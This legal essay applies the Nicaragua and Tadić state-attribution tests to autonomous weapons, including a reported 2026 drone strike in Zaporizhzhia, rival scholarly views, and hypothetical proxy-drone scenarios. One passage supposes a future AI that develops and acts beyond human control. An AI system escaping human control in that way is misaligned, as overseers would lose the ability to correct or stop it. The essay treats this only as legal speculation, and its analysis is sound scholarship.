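# The Nicaragua and Tadić state-attribution tests applied to autonomous weapons and AI

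## How the law decides whether an act is a state's, and the two control tests

State responsibility is the branch of international law under which a state answers for breaking its obligations. Because a state can act only through people, the law needs rules for deciding whose conduct counts as the state's own, a step lawyers call attribution. Attribution is simple for soldiers and ministers but hard for the rebels, militias, contractors and hackers whom governments pay, arm or advise, and two international courts have set different tests for them. The International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states, adopted "effective control" in its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*. This test requires the state to have controlled the particular operation in which the violation occurred. In the 1999 *Tadić* appeal, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia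 (ICTY), a United Nations tribunal that tried individuals for crimes in the Yugoslav wars, accepted "overall control" instead. An organised armed group meets this test if the state supported it and helped to organise, coordinate or plan its military activity in general.

Both tests concern a state's control over people. In writing about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated, "control" also refers to a person's control over a machine, and sometimes to anyone's control over the outcome. One kind of control can easily exist without another. For example, a government can closely control a militia that has little control over its own drones.

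### Attribution and breach

The rules on attribution come from the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments accept most of them as customary law, which binds states generally. Article 2 sets two conditions for responsibility: the conduct must be attributable to the state, and it must breach one of the state's obligations. Conduct can meet either condition without meeting the other. For example, an air force's bombing of an enemy ammunition depot is the state's act but may be lawful. Fault is not a further condition, and under the Commission's commentary the state's intentions are irrelevant unless the obligation itself requires intent, as the ban on genocide does. Conduct includes omissions. Albania, for example, was responsible for failing to warn ships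 of mines that it must have known were in its waters.

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state, whether the organ is legislative, executive, judicial or other, and whether it belongs to central or regional government. A body is an organ if domestic law makes it one, but a government cannot avoid responsibility by denying that status to a body that in fact acts as its organ. Article 5 extends attribution to bodies outside the state apparatus that domestic law empowers to exercise governmental authority, for as long as they are exercising it. The Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers, whose policing is attributed to the state but whose ticket sales are not. Attribution does not require proof that the government was controlling the company at the time.

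Under Article 7, a state is responsible for the conduct of an organ, or a body within Article 5, that acts in its official capacity, even if the actor exceeded its authority or disobeyed orders. In the *Caire* case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, failed, took him to the local barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their status and used the means that status gave them.

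Article 8 is for everyone else. Private conduct is normally not the state's. It becomes so if the state instructed a person or group to do what they did, or if they did it under the state's "direction or control". Instructions, direction and control are alternatives, so any one of them will do, but it must relate to the very conduct that amounted to the wrong. Effective control and overall control are rival answers to how much control that takes. (Whether a weapon that chooses its own targets calls for Article 4 or Article 8 is a separate argument, and it depends on who is using the weapon.)

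### Nicaragua: why paying for a war was not enough

From 1981 the United States backed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's Sandinista government. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice. The United States withdrew from the case after losing on jurisdiction, and the court had to piece together the facts from affidavits, official statements and press reports.

At paragraph 108, the Court held that US authorities had "largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organized" the FDN, one of the two main contra groups. According to press reports, the contras grew from about 500 in December 1981 to 12,000 in November 1983. The United States supplied radar coverage, aircraft and intelligence on Sandinista troop movements, and the contras decided and planned a number of operations at least in close collaboration with American advisers. Edgar Chamorro, a former FDN leader,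 said the CIA chose or approved the group's political leaders and general staff. He also said the CIA issued a directive in 1983 to spare farms and crops, and the opposite directive a year later.

Nicaragua argued that the contras' killings, kidnappings and torture were acts of the United States. The Court first asked, at paragraph 109, whether the contras depended on the United States so much, and the United States controlled them so much, that the law should equate them with an organ of its government. The contras came close to the required level of dependence. The Court accepted that for at least one period they could not have carried out their most significant operations without American support. But they remained active after the military aid stopped in October 1984, and their dependence in any case gave the United States only a potential for control. The Court found no clear evidence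 that the United States had used that potential "in all fields". A committee of the US House of Representatives had gone further, reporting that the United States could control the contras only by ending the aid.

In its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, the Court turned this part of its reasoning into a test of complete dependence, which applies only in exceptional cases. This test is the hardest to meet, but it also attributes the most conduct to the state. A group that is a mere instrument of the state counts as a state organ, so everything it does in that role is attributed to the state, even when it disobeys instructions. A claimant does not have to prove that the state controlled each operation.

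The contras did not meet that test, so Nicaragua needed another way to attribute particular atrocities to the United States. The Court set out the effective control test for this at paragraph 115. It was not enough that the United States had taken part, even in a "preponderant or decisive" way, in financing, organising, training and equipping the contras, selecting their targets and planning the whole of their operation. Nicaragua would have needed to show American "effective control" over the particular operations during which the violations happened. The Court reasoned that the contras could well have committed such acts without American control.

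The clearest example is a manual on psychological warfare that the CIA gave the FDN in 1983. It contained advice on "neutralizing" judges and officials in front of assembled villagers, and it discussed shooting civilians who tried to leave a town. The Court held the United States responsible for encouraging unlawful acts by producing the manual, but did not attribute to the United States any such acts that the contras later committed. The Court also found that the United States had breached the rules against intervention and the use of force by arming and training the contras. This finding needed no control test because the arming and training were acts of the United States' own officials.

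The Court reached a different conclusion about a smaller group, Latin Americans of unidentified nationality whom the CIA paid and called "Unilaterally Controlled Latino Assets", or UCLAs. It found at paragraph 80 that in early 1984 people paid by the CIA laid mines in Nicaraguan ports on the agency's instructions, with supervision and logistic support from US agents. UCLAs also raided oil installations, the port of Corinto and a naval base. US agents helped plan and direct these raids, the CIA provided a mother ship, and the US administration supplied speedboats, guns and ammunition. At paragraph 86 the Court attributed these attacks to the United States.

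By contrast, the Court did not attribute a September 1983 air raid on Managua's airport to the United States. A contra group claimed the raid, and a press report said the group had bought the aircraft from the CIA. Supplying the aircraft was not enough for attribution, and nothing showed that the CIA had planned the raid or that American personnel or UCLAs had taken part.

### Tadić: control of an organised group

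Duško Tadić was a Bosnian Serb tried for crimes committed in 1992 in the Prijedor district of Bosnia. Some of the charges were for "grave breaches" of the Geneva Conventions, which the tribunal could punish only if the war was international. The Yugoslav army formally withdrew from Bosnia on 19 May 1992. After that date, the fighting was international only if the Bosnian Serb army was acting on behalf of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, the state then made up of Serbia and Montenegro.

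The ICTY appeal judges looked first to the law of armed conflict. The Third Geneva Convention covers militias "belonging to" a party to a conflict, which implies some control, but no rule in that body of law specifies how much. So the judges turned to the general law of state responsibility (paragraphs 98 and 105). The trial judges had applied the *Nicaragua* test, but the appeal judges thought it was wrong for organised groups and gave two reasons.

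The Tadić judges relied partly on the purpose of attribution, which is to stop governments from acting through private people and then disowning them. They saw no reason why the same high degree of control should always be necessary. If a state hires someone to kidnap an official or blow up a power station, general authority over that person proves little, so a claimant must show specific instructions or public approval afterwards. But a hierarchical armed group has a chain of command and rules that its members normally follow, so whoever controls the group as a whole can expect to control what its members do. At paragraphs 121 and 122, the judges compared such groups with regular forces, reasoning that a state answers for soldiers who disobey orders and should answer in the same way for a militia it runs.

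The judges' other ground was practice, which they called determinative. They cited decisions in which courts had attributed the acts of armed groups to a state, or treated a group as acting for one, without looking for specific instructions. This ground is the weaker of the two, because few of the cases fit. In *Stephens* the killer belonged to an irregular auxiliary of Mexico's own army. In *Yeager* Iran's revolutionary guards were doing the work of police and customs officers as the old authorities collapsed, a situation now covered by its own rule in Article 9. *Loizidou* concerned northern Cyprus, where Turkey had large numbers of its own troops, and the judges conceded that the question there was control over an entity claiming to be a state. In *Jorgić* a German criminal court was deciding the same question as the *Tadić* judges, whether the Bosnian war was international.

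Paragraphs 131 and 137 set out the overall control test. The group must have a military organisation. The state must finance, train or equip it, or give it operational support, and must also have a role in organising, coordinating or planning its military actions. Money and weapons alone are not enough, since states had given the PLO and the ANC bases and military aid, and other states had not held the donors responsible for what those movements did. The state need not order particular operations, choose the targets or plan everything. The judges wanted more compelling evidence where the fighting took place outside the controlling state's territory, but thought the threshold easier to meet where a neighbouring state was using the group to expand its territory. They found that the Yugoslav army had overall control of the Bosnian Serb army in 1992, so the war had remained international.

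For individuals and unorganised groups, *Tadić* is as strict as *Nicaragua*. The judges still required specific instructions or later public approval, relying on the International Court's 1980 *Tehran* case. The students who stormed the American embassy had no instructions from the Iranian state, so the seizure was not at first Iran's act. It became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities had endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it. The two tests therefore differ only for groups with a command structure. The FDN had a general staff, and American advisers had helped to plan a number of its operations, so under overall control the United States would probably have been responsible for the FDN's atrocities.

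### Bosnian Genocide: the International Court's answer

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica. Belgrade had paid, armed and supplied the Bosnian Serb army. Bosnia's case against Serbia was the first in which one country sued another under the Genocide Convention (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007, *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*). In 2007 the International Court of Justice considered the possible routes of attribution in order when it decided *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*. It found that the Bosnian Serb army was not an organ of the Yugoslav state under Yugoslav law. It also found that the army was not completely dependent on Belgrade, because the Bosnian Serb leaders had kept a limited but real margin of independence, and it cited their differences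 with Belgrade over strategy (para. 394).

This ordering settled an earlier disagreement about how to read *Nicaragua*. The *Tadić* prosecutors had argued that the judgment contained two tests, one for treating a whole group as a state organ and another for particular operations. The appeal judges rejected this reading at paragraph 107, but in 2007 the International Court read its own judgment much as the prosecutors had.

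The remaining basis for attribution was Article 8. At paragraph 400, the Court required that the state had given instructions or exercised effective control for each operation in which violations occurred. General control over the army's actions was not enough. Bosnia argued for a looser test because genocide can consist of many acts spread over time and place, but the Court refused to change the rules of attribution according to the type of wrongful act.

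The Court's reasons for rejecting *Tadić* are at paragraphs 403 to 406. The Yugoslavia tribunal tried individuals and had no need to rule on state responsibility, so its view on that carried less authority than its findings on criminal law. The Court accepted that overall control might well be a suitable test for whether a war is international, but the state involvement needed for that need not be the same as the involvement needed to attribute a particular act in the war to the state. The Court also objected that a state answers only for its own conduct, and that overall control would make it responsible for wrongs barely connected to its organs.

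The Court found at paragraph 413 that members of the Bosnian Serb army's Main Staff had decided to kill the men of Srebrenica, without instructions from Belgrade and without its effective control, so the killings were not Serbia's act.

The International Court of Justice still held that Serbia had breached its duties under the Genocide Convention to prevent the genocide and to cooperate with the Yugoslavia tribunal. The duty to prevent is one of due diligence, which means a state must use the means reasonably available to it once it knows, or should know, of a serious risk. Belgrade had great influence over the Bosnian Serbs and did not use it. No control test applied to this failure, because the breach lay in the inaction of Serbia's own officials. However, the Court awarded no compensation, because Bosnia could not prove that Serbian action would have averted the massacre (paragraph 462).

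### Which test is the law

Antonio Cassese, one of the appeal judges in the ICTY's *Tadic Case* (1999), replied later in 2007 in the *European Journal of International Law*. He argued that the law of armed conflict had no test of its own, so the judges had to take one from the general law of state responsibility, and that they meant it as a general rule for organised groups. He also complained that the International Court had relied on its own precedent and on Article 8 without showing that state practice supported effective control.

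Cassese is right about what the tribunal did, as paragraph 104 of *Tadić* makes clear, but that does not show that the tribunal was right to borrow. The International Court is right that one test need not serve both purposes, because a state can fight a war through a proxy without every rape and murder by the proxy's men being the state's own act. Cassese's account of how the tribunal's judges reached their test does not answer this point. His complaint about practice is stronger, but it also applies to *Tadić*, which relies on several precedents that fit badly.

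The effective control test gives governments a reason to keep their distance, because a state can fund, arm and help plan a campaign and still avoid attribution by leaving the details to others. The duties of non-intervention and prevention close part of that gap, but Srebrenica shows how much they leave open. A dissent in the 2007 case took up this concern. According to its headnote, as reproduced in the Institute for Research of Genocide Canada's *Canadian Parliament Adopts Srebrenica Genocide Resolution*, overall control is the more appropriate test when a state and a group share the aim of committing international crimes. That would be a narrower change than Cassese wanted, and it would not have settled Srebrenica by itself, since Bosnia would still have had to prove the shared aim.

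The Commission had leaned towards the International Court's test in 2001. Paragraph 3 of its commentary on Article 8 says that conduct is attributable only if the state "directed or controlled the specific operation" and the conduct was an integral part of it. Paragraph 5 distinguishes *Tadić* as a case about individual guilt and the applicable rules of war, though it adds that the degree of control must be assessed case by case. In a claim against a state before the International Court, then, the test is effective control, and a claimant who can prove only overall control should expect to lose on attribution. Overall control is still used to decide whether a war is international, including by the International Criminal Court.

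### When a controlled group ignores its instructions

Article 7 does not help when the disobedient actor is private, so the Commission addresses this case in paragraph 8 of the same commentary. A state that merely gave lawful instructions to people who are not its organs generally does not take the risk that they will carry out those instructions unlawfully. A court should ask whether the wrongful conduct was really incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. But if the state had effective control of the people, their conduct is attributable to it even if they ignored particular instructions.

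The *Tadić* judges were stricter with states on this point. They gave the example of a private detective whom the authorities engage to protect a foreign diplomat but who mistreats him instead. At paragraph 119 they held that the state is responsible for the mistreatment because it gave the detective the task. Under the Commission's approach, the state would have a defence, at least if the mistreatment clearly went beyond the task.

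Two paragraphs of the commentary are also in some tension. Under paragraph 8, a state that controls an operation is responsible for what a fighter does during it even if he ignores an order, but under paragraph 3 it is not responsible for peripheral conduct that "escaped from the State's direction or control". If a militiaman shoots a prisoner against orders, either paragraph could apply, depending on whether he disobeyed within an operation the state still controlled or was no longer under its control at all. The Commission gave no formula for distinguishing these situations and left the matter to the facts of each case.

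## Autonomous weapons used by a state's own armed forces

When a state's own army uses an autonomous weapon, a claimant normally needs neither control test, because the army is a state organ under Article 4. Some lawyers doubt that this settles the matter, because once a weapon picks its own target, there may be no soldier who committed the act in question, and so no conduct to attribute.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

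On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators concluded that nobody was steering it. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which retells a New York Times investigation, gives their reasons. The Molniya drones used in the attack carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The investigators also found small Nvidia computers on board that cost a few hundred dollars each. The computer they examined was unencrypted, so they could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code showing what kinds of target it could recognise and attack.

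People had still decided where the drone went. According to the investigators, an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and near the end of the flight the software picks the object to hit, such as a propane tank. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that this drone failed to get round a building beside the station and exploded there without reaching a tank. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians.

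The evidence for all this comes from the Ukrainian side. Officials showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but Meduza notes that the New York Times article does not show the remains of the one that exploded beside the petrol station. Neither Meduza nor The Insider names the unit that launched it.

The strike made the news because the drone had no radio link, and *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) stresses that it had no connection to its original operator. The missing link hardly matters for attribution. If a unit of the Russian armed forces programmed and launched the drone, Article 4 makes the attack Russia's act. If a group outside the armed forces launched it, a claimant would have to prove under one of the control tests that Russia controlled the group, and control of the drone itself would be irrelevant.

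### Boutin's argument that a human must have caused the breach

Bérénice Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, argues for caution because a state can act only through human beings. The Articles on State Responsibility cover persons, groups of persons and bodies made up of persons, and she infers that a state is not responsible for harm that involves no human act or omission. She also argues that the human conduct must have caused the breach or contributed to it. If an operator supervises a machine but has no real power over what it does, his conduct may not meet this requirement, and a court must look for someone else whose decisions contributed to the breach.

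She works this out for four situations:

| Situation | Whose conduct Boutin relies on | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A soldier uses object-recognition software as a visual aid and can also see the target himself | The soldier's | Article 4 |
| An air defence system in automatic mode fires at incoming threats | That of the people who decided to deploy it and set its limits | Article 4 |
| Software suggests targets and an operator approves or rejects them | The operator's, or that of the people who adopted the software if his approval was superficial | Article 4 |
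| A future AI develops and behaves beyond human control | Perhaps no human's, in which case the AI's own | Article 8 |

The air defence operator may be able to abort the attack, but has very little time to do so and little idea of what is happening. Boutin therefore focuses on the decision to deploy the system and the limits people set for it. Decision-support software raises a similar problem, because it processes more data than a person could check and people tend to follow its recommendations. But the commanders who adopted it had the chance to ask about its limitations and decide when it was safe to use.

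Boutin departs from Article 4 only in her last case, an independent and perhaps sentient AI, which she treats as speculative. The link between such a system and any human decision might be too weak for attribution. A court could instead apply Article 8 and treat the AI itself as acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. This troubles her because it implies that AI systems are independent agents with some degree of subjectivity, which would indirectly support giving them moral agency or legal personality. She would prefer the law to preserve the role of humans.

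She offers Article 8 so that the state remains responsible in this last case, and she concludes that military AI creates no responsibility gap for states. Rohit Gupta's *Who Let the Bots Out* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) misreads her as absolving the state here. The Zaporizhzhia drone would be an easy case for her. It belongs with the air defence systems because people had set its destination and the kinds of object it would attack, even though it chose the final target alone.

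Article 8 would in any case be a poor basis for holding the state responsible. An AI that acts beyond human control is by definition outside the state's effective control. Relying on the state's instructions would not help much either, because a state that gave lawful instructions could generally deny responsibility if the AI carried them out unlawfully. The state's defence would therefore grow stronger as the machine became more independent. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska 2022) cites scholars who have already argued that states are not responsible for fully autonomous machines without direct and effective control over them. The overall control test would not help, because it applies only to organised armed groups.

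The complete dependence test adds nothing when a state's own soldiers use a drone, because the soldiers are already state organs. The International Court of Justice devised the test for groups such as the contras, which can survive a loss of funding or disagree with their backer about strategy. A drone can do neither and depends on its army for everything, so it would meet the test, as would any other weapon, including a rifle.

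### Gaeta's reply: the weapon is a tool

Paola Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, rejects the requirement of a human cause. Roberto Ago, the Commission's rapporteur whose reports underlie the attribution rules, wrote that attribution had "nothing to do with a link of natural causality". On this view, an act becomes the state's only because a legal rule makes it so. The Commission repeated the point in its 2001 commentary. For Gaeta, attribution depends on whether the people concerned were performing a function of the state. Soldiers launching an attack are doing so whatever weapon they use, and an autonomous weapon is only their tool. Even if it hits something they did not intend, the attack is theirs and therefore the state's.

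She also finds Boutin's scheme inconsistent, because if deciding to deploy an automatic air defence system is a close enough cause of what it later shoots down, deciding to deploy a more advanced system should be too. Boutin could answer that the people who set an air defence system's limits have shaped the outcome, and that nobody does so in the same way when a system evolves by itself. But this is a difference of degree, and Boutin does not say how much human influence is enough.

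Boutin suggests that if an AI counted as an agent, Article 7 could make the state responsible even when the AI exceeded its authority. Gaeta objects in a footnote that Article 7 applies only to those whose conduct is attributable under Articles 4 to 6, which excludes anyone whose conduct is attributed under Article 8. Gaeta is right about the text, and the mistake is a problem for Boutin because she wanted Article 8 to cover an AI that exceeds its orders.

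Gaeta adds two arguments from the law of war. The first rests on Article 91 of the First Additional Protocol, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces", and some commentators read it as covering even what soldiers do in a private capacity. The second is that the rules on prohibited attacks bind the warring parties directly. She contrasts these rules with the duty to rescue people at sea, under which states must require the master of a ship to help. Lawyers now debate whether that duty applies to a ship with no master on board. The ban on attacking civilians does not raise this problem, because the state itself must obey it, whatever weapon it uses.

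Gaeta and Boutin agree more than Gaeta's article suggests, since both attribute the conduct of the weapons that armies now use to the state. Gaeta describes Boutin's problem case as a weapon whose operator cannot intervene. But Boutin attributes the conduct of such weapons to the state when she discusses air defence, and her problem case is a far more advanced AI that does not exist.

Gaeta has the stronger argument on the principle. The International Court took much the same approach to a simpler weapon in *Nicaragua*. Nobody chose which ships the mines in Nicaragua's ports would damage, and the Court attributed the mining to the United States because of who had laid the mines and on whose instructions, without asking who controlled a mine when it went off. Her argument does require someone to have used the weapon, however. If a system that a crew had left on standby began an attack that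 nobody ordered, the relevant conduct would be switching it on or failing to switch it off. Either would be attributable, but a claimant relying on the failure to switch it off would have to show that the crew had a duty to act.

### Pacholska's proposal to treat the weapon as an agent

Pacholska reaches the same result as Gaeta through the commander's responsibility. She points out that lawyers often misunderstand what it means for a weapon to "select" a target. Existing systems, such as the guns that defend warships against missiles, compare sensor data with patterns that people have defined. The commander who authorises such a weapon is responsible for using it lawfully, and he breaks the law if he uses it when he cannot foresee that it will engage only lawful targets. Because he is a state organ, his breach is attributable to the state. A claimant does not have to prove that the commander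 was at fault or that his decision physically caused the harm.

She thinks this could become unfair if armies ever field fully autonomous weapons, by which she means machine-learning systems that can change their own rules of operation beyond a framework set in advance. Such a weapon might malfunction even though it had passed its legal review and the commander had used it in conditions like those of its tests. If the state's responsibility depends on the commander's wrongdoing, she argues, he would then have to face disciplinary or even criminal charges.

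Pacholska's solution is to read Article 4 as covering "organs or agents" and to treat the weapon as an agent of the state. She borrows the idea from the International Court's *Reparation for Injuries* opinion, which defined an agent of the United Nations as "any person through whom it acts". In her view, nothing in that definition excludes objects. The weapon would not acquire rights or moral standing, and the state would answer for it as it answers for its soldiers. She presents this as a proposal for changing the law, and it has never been tried.

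Pacholska deals only briefly with the obstacle posed by the word "person", and Gupta, on Verfassungsblog, objects that she gives no basis for the idea in the law of responsibility. Her reason for wanting it is also weaker than it looks, because a state can breach an obligation even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Pacholska accepts this when she calls state responsibility an objective regime. Holding the state responsible for the attack would not oblige it to prosecute the commander.

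The proposal would be more useful where the commander had done everything the law required. He would then have committed no wrongful act to attribute to the state, and a court could look instead at the machine's own conduct in firing at civilians. But Pacholska also argues that the ban on attacking civilians is partly about intention. A machine has no intentions in the legal sense. If a breach requires intention, treating the weapon as an agent would attribute its conduct to the state, but the claimant still could not show a breach.

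### When an attack on civilians is a mistake

A state defending its use of an autonomous weapon would therefore do better to contest breach than attribution. The most important rules are the principle of distinction, which forbids attacks on civilians, and the principle of precaution, which requires an attacker to do everything feasible to check that a target is lawful.

Pacholska illustrates the problem with an imaginary army base whose automatic defence system can fire at people. Villagers carrying machetes for protection flee towards the base from an armed group. The system flags them as a threat, and they ignore its light and audio warnings. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check, they wrongly confirm that the group is hostile, and he authorises fire. In the other, the system is fully autonomous and fires without any check. Pacholska thinks the first attack may be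 lawful, if the commander could feasibly have done no more, because he made an honest and reasonable mistake. It makes no difference whether software or sentries misled him. The second attack breaches both principles because nobody verified the target.

Whether an honest mistake is a defence remains open. Pacholska thinks it is, though she calls the support for this view modest. In 2005, a claims commission for the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia declined to find Eritrean shelling unlawful where the evidence did not suggest an intention to target civilians. In 2017, the English High Court described the principle of distinction as a ban on "intentional attacks against civilians", but it was deciding a case about arms exports and may not have needed to say this. Israel, New Zealand and the United States have taken similar positions.

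Gaeta takes the opposite view, that an attacker who makes an honest mistake can still break many of these rules, including the ban on attacking civilians. The treaty text favours her, because the First Additional Protocol requires wilfulness for the grave breach of attacking civilians but does not mention it in the basic ban. If she is right, a state is responsible for a software error in an autonomous weapon however careful the officer who relied on the software was. Pacholska's view would let the state avoid responsibility by showing that the officer was careful.

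The Zaporizhzhia strike does not fit neatly into this debate. If the petrol station had no military use, sending a drone to attack it was unlawful, regardless of the software's part in choosing a tank. If the station was a lawful target, perhaps because it supplied troops with fuel, the argument would be about the three deaths. A court would ask whether the Russians should have expected civilian harm disproportionate to the military gain, and whether they had taken feasible precautions, including in their choice of weapon. An honest mistake would be hard to plead, because the defence requires a person who reasonably believed something false about the target, and a drone's failure to get round a building is no sign that anyone did.

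Russia might instead plead force majeure, which excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to comply. Gaeta doubts that an unintended strike by an autonomous weapon could easily meet these conditions. Pacholska writes that lawyers usually accept the plea for a simple mechanical malfunction, which she distinguishes from a design failure. An experimental guidance system that cannot avoid a building looks much more like a design failure. A state also cannot plead force majeure for a risk it has assumed, and Ukraine says that Russia had been testing these drones over Zaporizhzhia since May.

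One response to these problems is to drop the fault requirement. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed in her 2016 article *War Torts* that states should be held accountable for serious violations of the law of war involving autonomous weapons even when no individual acted intentionally or recklessly. Boutin cites her work in discussing strict liability, under which someone who conducts a lawful but dangerous activity must compensate for the harm it causes, even if they took care. International law already has special liability rules for space objects.

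Under a war torts scheme, victims would not have to prove what a commander knew. But states would first have to agree to the scheme and decide what it covers. If a state pays only for violations, a court must still decide whether a mistaken attack is one. If it pays for all harm to civilians, it will also pay for incidental deaths that the law of war now permits. It would then owe compensation for an autonomous drone's error but not for the same error by a pilot. That difference is defensible if autonomous weapons are unusually unpredictable, but much less so if they make fewer mistakes than pilots.

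Boutin also argues that a state can breach its obligations before anyone fires the weapon. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol obliges states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. She argues that states must test systems they buy as well as those they build, and must stop developing or redesign a system that cannot comply with the law. A state could then be responsible for adopting such a system even if each attack with it was an honest mistake. This would be hard to prove, because the state that holds the test results has the most reason to keep them secret.

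### Meaningful human control and the UN talks

Much of the public argument about autonomous weapons concerns "meaningful human control", a proposed standard for how far people must direct a weapon's use of force. This standard is unrelated to the control in *Nicaragua* and *Tadić*. Just Security treats it as a question of compliance, asking how much human control drone strikes need to satisfy the law of war. A state that removes people from targeting may find it harder to verify targets and may therefore breach that law, but the attack is still attributable to the state.

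Confusing the two kinds of control could allow a government to argue that an attack was not the state's act, since nobody controlled the weapon. Gaeta similarly warns that states could blame prohibited attacks on software whose behaviour nobody can explain or predict. The standard is also difficult to apply where it belongs. Boutin argues that an operator using software that recommends targets can approve each strike without being able to judge it.

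Whether the law should require such control is disputed. According to El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026), the Red Cross strongly opposes AI weapons with no human involved, while some experts argue that they are safer. Diplomats have discussed the issue at the UN in Geneva since 2014. In 2019 the UN group of governmental experts produced eleven guiding principles but could not agree on a definition of the weapons.

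In its 2022 report, which Pacholska quotes, the group stated that a state is responsible for all its internationally wrongful acts, including those that may involve autonomous weapons, and that the humans who plan and conduct attacks must comply with the law of war. This restates the general rule without adding a special one for machines, and it does not settle whether an honest mistake is a breach. A 2024 summit on military AI went a little further, declaring that responsibility and accountability "can never be transferred to machines".

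In May 2025 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on states to agree by 2026 on a binding instrument to regulate and ban autonomous weapons (UN Geneva, 2025). The United States, Russia and India have maintained that existing law should govern them. A treaty requiring meaningful human control would give victims another breach to allege. If the state had left people out of the decision, victims might not have to argue about whether it made an honest mistake. They would still rely on Article 4 to attribute the breach to the state.

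## Autonomous weapons used by armed groups and companies that a state backs

When rebels or contractors launch the weapon, Article 4 usually does not settle attribution, which then depends largely on the control tests. No court appears to have applied either test to an autonomous weapon, so the conclusions below are inferred from judgments about human fighters unless a source is named.

### A supplier that becomes more involved

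Suppose a government backs an organised rebel force in a neighbouring country, and one of the rebels' drones hits a market and kills civilians.

If the government gave the rebels only money and autonomous drones, the strike would not be attributable to the government under either test, because money and weapons alone are not enough even for overall control. The drones' autonomy makes no difference, because the rebels decide where and when to launch them, as with any other weapon.

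If the government also trains the rebels and helps to plan their campaign, it probably has overall control, so the strike is its act even if the government knew nothing about it. The planning is decisive because *Tadić* treats training, like money, as support. Maddocks (2025), in *Iran and Its Proxies*, similarly thinks Iran might have had overall control of the Shia militias it trained and equipped in Syria, because it also sent Revolutionary Guard officers to guide the fighting. The government in the example would still lack effective control, because in *Nicaragua* even a preponderant part in planning was not enough.

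Suppose next that the government itself trains the drones' target-recognition model and updates it remotely. This strengthens the case for overall control. The updates might even make evidence of the joint planning unnecessary, if the government adds fuel trucks to the model because the rebels are about to attack supply lines. Fixing software faults would be closer to maintenance. The government probably still lacks effective control, though a claimant could now make a serious argument that it has it.

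Finally, the government's server must approve every mission and can abort it. If officials examine each mission before approving it, the government probably has effective control, because it decides whether each operation goes ahead. Their approval is also an act of the state under Article 4, so a claimant could challenge it directly. The government would remain responsible if the drone mistook the market for an approved target nearby, because the mistake happened within an operation it controlled. The government would not be responsible if the rebels bypassed the server. Approving drone missions also would not make it responsible for a massacre by the rebels' infantry on the same day, because, as Maddocks stresses, a claimant must satisfy Article 8 for each act separately.

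### Does choosing targets in advance count as control?

Whoever trains a model to recognise tanks and fuel trucks partly decides what a rebel group's drones that use it will attack. But the International Court of Justice, in *Nicaragua v. United States*, treated "the choosing of targets" as a sign of only partial dependency and did not accept that it amounted to effective control.

The contras were free to ignore the targets they were given, while a drone applies its supplier's categories on every flight, and a claimant could rely on that difference. But the rebels still decide which road the drone will search and on what day, so a court would probably treat a general category such as "fuel truck" as part of the equipment. It might decide otherwise if the government loaded images of one particular ship the night before a raid on a port. The government would then have picked the target of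 a specific operation, much as American agents helped to plan the raids that the Court attributed to the United States.

Another argument rests on the word "direction" in Article 8. Maddocks cites a footnote in which James Crawford, the Commission's last rapporteur on the subject, suggests that direction could mean a continuing relationship in which hints are enough. Weekly updates to a target list would fit that description well. But Maddocks finds no state practice or case law that treats direction as separate from effective control.

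A government that trained the model to attack ambulances would be in a worse position. If it told the rebels to use the drones for that purpose, they would be acting on its instructions. If it hid from them that the drones would target ambulances, they would not be acting on its instructions, but its own officials would have arranged the attacks, and a claimant could rely on the officials' conduct under Article 4.

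Remote updates also make the rebels dependent on their supplier, but hardly enough to meet the complete dependence test. Rebels who have their own infantry and income would not meet it just because one of their weapons needs new software. According to Maddocks, the European Court of Human Rights is the only international court that has ever found that an armed group met this test, in the case of the Russian-backed separatists in eastern Ukraine.

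### A power to stop attacks that is never used

Maddocks argues that a state should be responsible if it has enough authority over a group to control the acts that make up an operation or to order them to stop. She takes this reading of effective control from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a non-binding statement of the law on cyber operations written by experts. But she accepts that the International Court's stricter version carries more authority. The Court asks whether the state "directed or enforced" the violations, and a state that could abort an operation but doesn't has done neither.

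Much would depend on whether the state's officials monitor the flights. An officer who watches each flight live and lets it continue is making a decision about that operation, and a court could reasonably call this control. A government that keeps an emergency shut-off but does not monitor the flights has only a potential for control, like the American power to cut off the contras' aid. The same is true of a government whose server approves mission requests automatically, unless officials have set rules that actually prevent some missions.

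### Unpredictable weapons

Zigane (2026), in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, argues that AI makes effective control extremely difficult to prove, because people have less control over the weapons and the algorithms are opaque. This argument confuses control of a machine with control of a group. If a government's officers ran the rebels' operation, they still ran it even if the drone behaved unexpectedly. Similarly, the effective control test does not require the state to have controlled a militiaman's aim when he shoots the wrong person.

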